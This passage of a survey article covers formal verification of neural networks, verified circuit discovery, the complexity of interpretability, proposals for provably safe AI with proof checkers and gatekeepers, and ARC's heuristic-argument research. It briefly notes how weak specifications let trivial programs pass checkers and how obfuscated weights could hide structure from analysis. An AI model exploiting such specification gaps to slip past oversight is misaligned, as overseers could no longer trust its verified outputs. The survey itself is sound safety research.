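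A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0 percent for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the explanation, since a correct explanation can give a weak guarantee if it is translated poorly into a proof. But the usual experimental test, which changes a network's internal values and observes the output, also failed to show whether the explanation was correct, because it gave similar results for a network to which the explanation could not apply.

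They also mention a study by Yip and colleagues of networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. The ReLU units in these networks approximate an integral, which let the researchers bound the network's error in linear time. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account.

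*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck for larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. It examines a possible starting point, crosscoders, which describe a model's activity using features shared across layers, but leaves constructing a formal proof to later work.

### Comparing a circuit with the whole network

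Many interpretability studies make the more modest claim that a few components of a network (a circuit in the informal sense) are enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually test this claim on sample inputs, with all other components fixed at constant values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove it for every input in a continuous region.

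The method combines the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, dropping each one if the verifier can prove that the rest still agrees with the full network.

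Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search based on samples, on four kinds of images, with 100 circuits for each. The components were single units for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other three.

| Images | Components (samples) | Circuits that agree on the whole region (samples) | Components (verifier) | Time per circuit (verifier) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
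| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits found by verified search all agree with the network on the whole region, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it produced differ from the network somewhere close to the sampled inputs.

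A search that drops components one at a time can stop too early. Suppose a network takes the XOR of three components that output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Dropping either copy alone changes the result, but dropping both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions that ensure this property. Even then, a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

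These proofs establish that the circuit agrees with the network, not that either is correct. If someone also proved that the circuit meets a specification by a wide enough margin, the network would meet it too, at least in that region. But this doesn't avoid the computation needed to verify the network, because the verifier has already had to analyse the network and the circuit together. The method can therefore only scale as far as the verifier does, and the experiments cover only image networks of the size used in the competition.

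### Closing quotes in a modified model the size of GPT-2

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reaches a larger scale by changing the model. One task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a quotation, and another is to do the same for square and curly brackets. A solver, which decides logical formulas about numbers, checks four claims about a circuit:

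- It makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt in a fixed list.
- Irrelevant changes to a prompt don't affect its choice.
- Each connection is necessary for at least one prompt.
- Small changes to its final internal vector don't affect its choice.

In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, circuits with three connections for quotes and six for brackets passed all four checks on 128 inputs each.

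Somani first made a model the size of GPT-2 easier to encode by replacing softmax with a piecewise-linear function and the usual activation with a variant of ReLU. Further training then made it possible to remove all 25 normalisation steps with almost no extra loss. Somani still found no small, exact circuits in this model. A quote circuit with 17 connections got one of 512 new prompts wrong. Small bracket circuits got 247 and then 255 of 256 new prompts right, but a perfect score on 512 required a circuit with all 144 attention heads, which is too large to explain much.

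So Somani built a circuit that the solver could check. Somani replaced the attention scores of two heads with short symbolic programs, then further trained only weights in those heads. One of the two heads was unnecessary, so the final circuit runs from the token embeddings through the first feedforward step and the other head to the output. It has three connections and passes all four checks on 1,280 prompts. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

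Running the circuit on each of the 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the first claim. The solver is more useful for the last claim, which covers infinitely many small changes. Neither result extends to prompts outside the list, where Somani reports a counterexample.

The circuit also isn't the only part of the model that can close quotes. Before Somani installed any program, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right with the two heads chosen for replacement switched off. The proof doesn't cover how the original model closes quotes, and the modified model's perfect score on the list was measured, not proved. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues more generally that preserving a behaviour does not identify one circuit as its mechanism.

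The solver can also show that an explanation is wrong. In another experiment, a proposed program for tracking quotes matched all the sample data, but the solver found that the program gave the wrong answer on a three-token input, a double quote between two exclamation marks.

### How hard it is to find an explanation

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, determine the complexity of many searches for circuits in feedforward networks. Deciding whether some circuit with at most k components gives the same answer as the network on a given input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the circuit, but a network with 1,000 components has more than 10⁵⁷ sets of 30 components.

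If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP. Its typical question has the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, the answers agree?" Even with a perfect verifier to check each candidate circuit, someone would still have to search through the candidates. Many of the problems remain hard when the network's depth or the circuit's size is small, and many are hard to approximate.

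Some weaker requirements are easy to meet. For a single input, Adolfi and colleagues can find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains at least one component it can't do without, in polynomial time. If keeping none of the components fails and keeping all of them works, then adding them one at a time, in any order, must at some point turn failure into success. Binary search finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 components. But the circuit may also contain many useless components, and for a whole region of inputs, each test is itself a verification problem.

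Scoring each connection separately does not always work either. Tan and colleagues show that the effect of changing one connection can depend on another that feeds into the same component, much like the two copies of x₁ that cancel.

### From checking to discovery

In the successful cases, an explanation of how the network works lets a verifier check it with less computation, and a bad explanation can't make a faulty model pass. Much of the work shifts from checking the network to finding that explanation, because gradient descent provides only weights.

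Explanations can't remove the worst-case hardness, because no explanation can lead to a short proof where none exists. Whether training usually produces networks with short proofs is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. The cubic proof gave a high guarantee for the 151 models that find the largest number, while the proof for shuffles worked well for fewer than half of the networks. Since the checking is sound, AI systems could search for explanations and write the proofs without anyone having to trust the systems, so progress would be less limited by how many proofs people can write by hand.

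The largest models with published weights have around a trillion parameters, more than 100 million times as many as the models of Gross and colleagues. The number of layers may be a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. The argument that reduced 64⁴ inputs to about 64³ cases relies on each number in the input making a separate, additive contribution. From the second layer on, attention works with vectors that already mix information from several tokens, so the argument no longer applies. The allowance for structureless errors can also grow with every layer.

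## Proposals for provably safe AI

Several proposals would require powerful AI systems to come with mathematical proofs of safety. In the best-known proposal, the AI can remain a black box as long as it produces a program or a simple controller, together with a proof that a small, trusted checker can confirm. This mostly avoids having to prove things about a trained network with billions of weights, which critics often assume is necessary and which would run into the hardness theorems.

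### Code that carries its own proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this requirement to hardware, so that graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a valid proof. AI would write the code and the proofs, while people would keep control of the specifications and the proof checker.

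They expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way "will generally not be neural networks", because their inner workings look too messy to verify. In their view, networks are valuable because they are easy to train. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software should be able to run it just as efficiently. A language model could write that software directly, or interpretability tools could extract it from the trained network.

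In reply to Dickson (2024), whose *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticises such plans, Omohundro similarly argued that designers can choose systems that are easy to verify. This was his answer to the common objection that the halting problem makes it impossible to verify software in general, which he says nobody needs to do.

For example, suppose a large network controls the heater of a boiler that must never get more than 100 degrees hotter than the room. Each minute the boiler loses a tenth of its excess temperature, and then the heater adds at most 8 degrees, a cap enforced by a limiter between the network and the heater. If the boiler starts no more than 80 degrees above the room, then a minute later it is at most 0.9 × 80 + 8 = 80 degrees above it. The same step applies to every later minute, so the boiler stays within the limit whatever the network does, and the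 proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

Checking a proof takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof can take exponential time, but it gets much easier if the prover can split the task. A proof of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two separate halves of 20 symbols have about two million in total. But the prover first has to find a suitable halfway point, such as the 80-degree bound in the boiler proof.

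The hardness theorems don't rule out this plan, because they concern the worst case and the AI chooses which program to verify. If it can't find a proof for one program, it can write another, since it only needs one that performs the task and has a short proof.

It is unclear whether such a program exists for every valuable task. Anyone can rewrite a network as code, with one line for each multiplication, but that code is as hard to verify as the network. The plan needs a more orderly program, and Huang and colleagues have recovered such programs only from small transformers on simple tasks. The extracted program wouldn't have to match the network exactly, though. Since the proof is about the program, an extraction mistake could make the program less useful, but the program would still meet the specification.

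Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because computers have only finitely many states. This is true, but the proof that a system is safe may be just a list of all cases, far too long to write down. If NP and coNP differ, some safe systems have no short proof of any kind. A failed search for a proof therefore doesn't show that an attack exists, and a rule that nothing may run without a proof would block some safe systems.

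### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

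The guarantee doesn't have to be a proof that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | test results, from ad hoc tests to randomly generated ones |
| 4–5 | an automated search for failures |
| 6–7 | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
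| 8 | such a search, with a bound on how much it has covered so far |
| 9 | a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. For a large network, that level provides little assurance if the verifier only tests inputs one at a time. With 300 input bits, a trillion tests per second for a billion years would cover less than one part in 10⁶¹ of the possible inputs. A useful guarantee requires reasoning about many inputs at once, which is the problem the hardness theorems describe for trained networks.

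But the framework also allows a verifier to check the AI's output instead of the AI. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust, and the verifier must show that the two programs behave the same. Comparing two programs can be hard, but nobody has to prove anything about the language model, and it can supply the proof along with the translation. A household robot is a harder case because it acts continuously and each action matters. Its designers must either verify the network that chooses the actions or find something like the boiler's limiter. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests monitors that check the world model's assumptions during the drive and switch to a backup system when an assumption fails.

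Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. The proof in the example holds for the boiler as modeled, but if the real boiler is better insulated than the designers thought and loses only 5 percent of its excess temperature per minute, it can pass the 100-degree limit within six minutes.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37 percent. An error rate of one in a million would raise the bound to 99.9 percent, but evidence for that rate would have to come from outside the proof.

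### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting these ideas into practice with a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

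The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research because frontier models would probably soon acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. It now supports eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann, the new director, writes in a May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient.

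Cybersecurity suits formal proof better than most other areas because the systems are digital, the requirements are often precise, and engineers can write the software with a proof in mind. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. The seL4 operating-system kernel, which has a correctness proof, is a successful precedent. In a US military research programme, it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

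ARIA still aims to verify systems that contain neural networks. Ammann concedes that it may be infeasible to find a closed-form proof that a network keeps a power grid stable, and suggests "neural certificates" instead. One kind is a trained function that defines a set of safe states and comes with a check that the system can never leave this set. In the boiler example, "at most 80 degrees above the room" defines such a set. ARIA's *Funded projects* page specifies that the programme's certificates should cover a controller combined with a world model.

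Complexity theory partly supports this approach. Bournez and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether a ReLU block run repeatedly, with no time limit, ever reaches a bad state. A certificate replaces this question with whether any state inside the set leads to one outside it in a single step. If the controller, the certificate and the world model are all ReLU networks, a complete verifier can always answer that question, though it may need exponential time.

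The same undecidability theorem shows that some safe blocks have no certificate of this kind, however large. If every safe block had one, an algorithm could search for a certificate and a counterexample in parallel, and one of the two searches would always succeed, which would make the problem decidable.

The table compares the different things these proposals ask someone to establish.

| Claim | Example | Main obstacle |
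| --- | --- | --- |
| A trained network meets a specification on every allowed input | an image classifier that ignores small changes | coNP-complete for ReLU networks, undecidable for several kinds of transformer |
| A single step never leaves a certified set | a neural controller for a power grid | coNP-hard in the worst case |
| A supplied proof is valid | a firewall, or a program that an AI translated | finding the proof in the first place |
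| An action does no harm in the physical world | a household robot | defining harm and modelling the world |

### When the specification concerns the physical world

Dickson's critique addresses the last row of the table. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

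In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. Under their plan, the software would output only designs that were provably safe for humans, and the DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that such a proof would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It would also require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

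A more modest specification would be easy to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. If the specification is that no order may contain any of the listed sequences, a circuit as simple as the one that detects a backdoor's trigger phrase can enforce it. Verifying such a machine's software is quite feasible. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or a customer who orders a listed one in short pieces from several suppliers. Circuit complexity is almost irrelevant to this gap between what a specification covers and what people care about.

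Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is weaker than it looks because a dangerous AI needs only one working plan and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

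Omohundro's reply about designing for verification works well for software but is a weaker answer to Dickson, because nobody designed human biology to be verifiable. One commenter in the same discussion, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, still called the proposals Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic". The FAR.AI talk is also positive about verified software, but argues that it cannot replace other work on AI safety and that banning generally capable AI in favour of verified tools would be uncompetitive.

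Some critics appeal to complexity theory. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* describes work in progress showing that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Such a result is not a strong objection on its own. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up on a problem and is now a reason to try other approaches, since good tools exist for many practical cases. Proof-carrying code also leaves the hard search for a proof to whoever writes the program.

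### What stronger provers change

The best system Tegmark and Omohundro cited in their paper could prove 82.6 percent of the theorems in the Metamath database. In the discussion of Dickson's critique, Omohundro predicted that AI would match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and he expected this to make many safety applications possible.

AI provers have improved quickly since 2023. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with computer-checked proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) learned to split a theorem into subgoals, the kind of division that Tegmark and Omohundro hoped would make the search for proofs manageable.

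This progress makes proof-carrying code more realistic. So little software has proofs mainly because they take so much effort to write, and Ammann notes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. If AI can do most of the work, proving a firewall or an operating-system kernel correct may become practical. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects are meant to test whether AI can help produce such proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

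Stronger provers help less with trained networks. They make proofs easier to find, but they can't create a short proof where none exists.

AI's successes in mathematics may also be a poor guide to verifying networks. Olympiad setters choose problems with short solutions. AI systems solve research problems too, including hundreds of open problems solved by OpenAI's systems, but mathematicians tend to work on statements they expect to be true or false for a reason. A trained network may behave well for no reason short enough to write down.

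A reliable proof checker also makes the specification the weakest point. Dalrymple expects a checker to be harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. But if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. Ammann therefore expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will need to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions.

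### Heuristic arguments instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is pursuing a weaker guarantee. It says it is trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its researchers want to replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Gross and colleagues suggested this sort of remedy for structureless errors. A researcher using a heuristic argument would predict that such errors mostly cancel, and revise the estimate if someone showed that they line up.

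The approach relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output.

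The conjecture concerns circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. On average, 1,024 of them would do so, and the probability that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P therefore almost certainly has special structure. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns final zeros into ones.

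ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a string of advice and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. ARC's version is much weaker because it lets the verifier make mistakes on unusual circuits.

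However, the verifier's acceptance doesn't prove that a circuit has property P. Some circuits leave the first ten of their 30 bits unchanged and scramble the other 20 with no visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, about 37 percent of these circuits have property P by chance. The verifier must accept all of those, and it presumably can't tell them apart from the rest, so it will also accept many circuits without the property. Such a verifier would assess whether a safety claim is plausible, and some of the claims it accepts would be false.

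The work so far neither proves nor refutes the conjecture. ARC's Eric Neyman writes in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they may be unable to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

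Judging whether a neural network's behavior is a coincidence requires knowing what a typical network does. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) prove that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU doesn't, because its average is about 0.4, but subtracting that average fixes the problem. They propose random wide networks that meet the condition as a test case for the conjecture.

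The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile turned to a more concrete goal, described in its post *Competing with sampling*, of outperforming random sampling as a way to understand a network's outputs. It aims to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For a single ReLU unit with a standard normal input, the average output can be calculated directly as 0.399, while the average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extends this approach to whole feedforward networks by carrying such statistics from layer to layer. For wide networks with random weights, the estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

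Trained networks are much harder because training adds structure that the default assumptions miss. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer describes a plan to detect that structure, give it to the estimator as advice, and then train the model until its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. The plan could cover failures too rare to show up in any test. It would still require a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which ARC has recently thought very little about.

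Cryptography poses a further obstacle, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network could find the hidden structure. ARC therefore wants to watch the structure form during training. Encoding that structure as advice is still an open problem, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.
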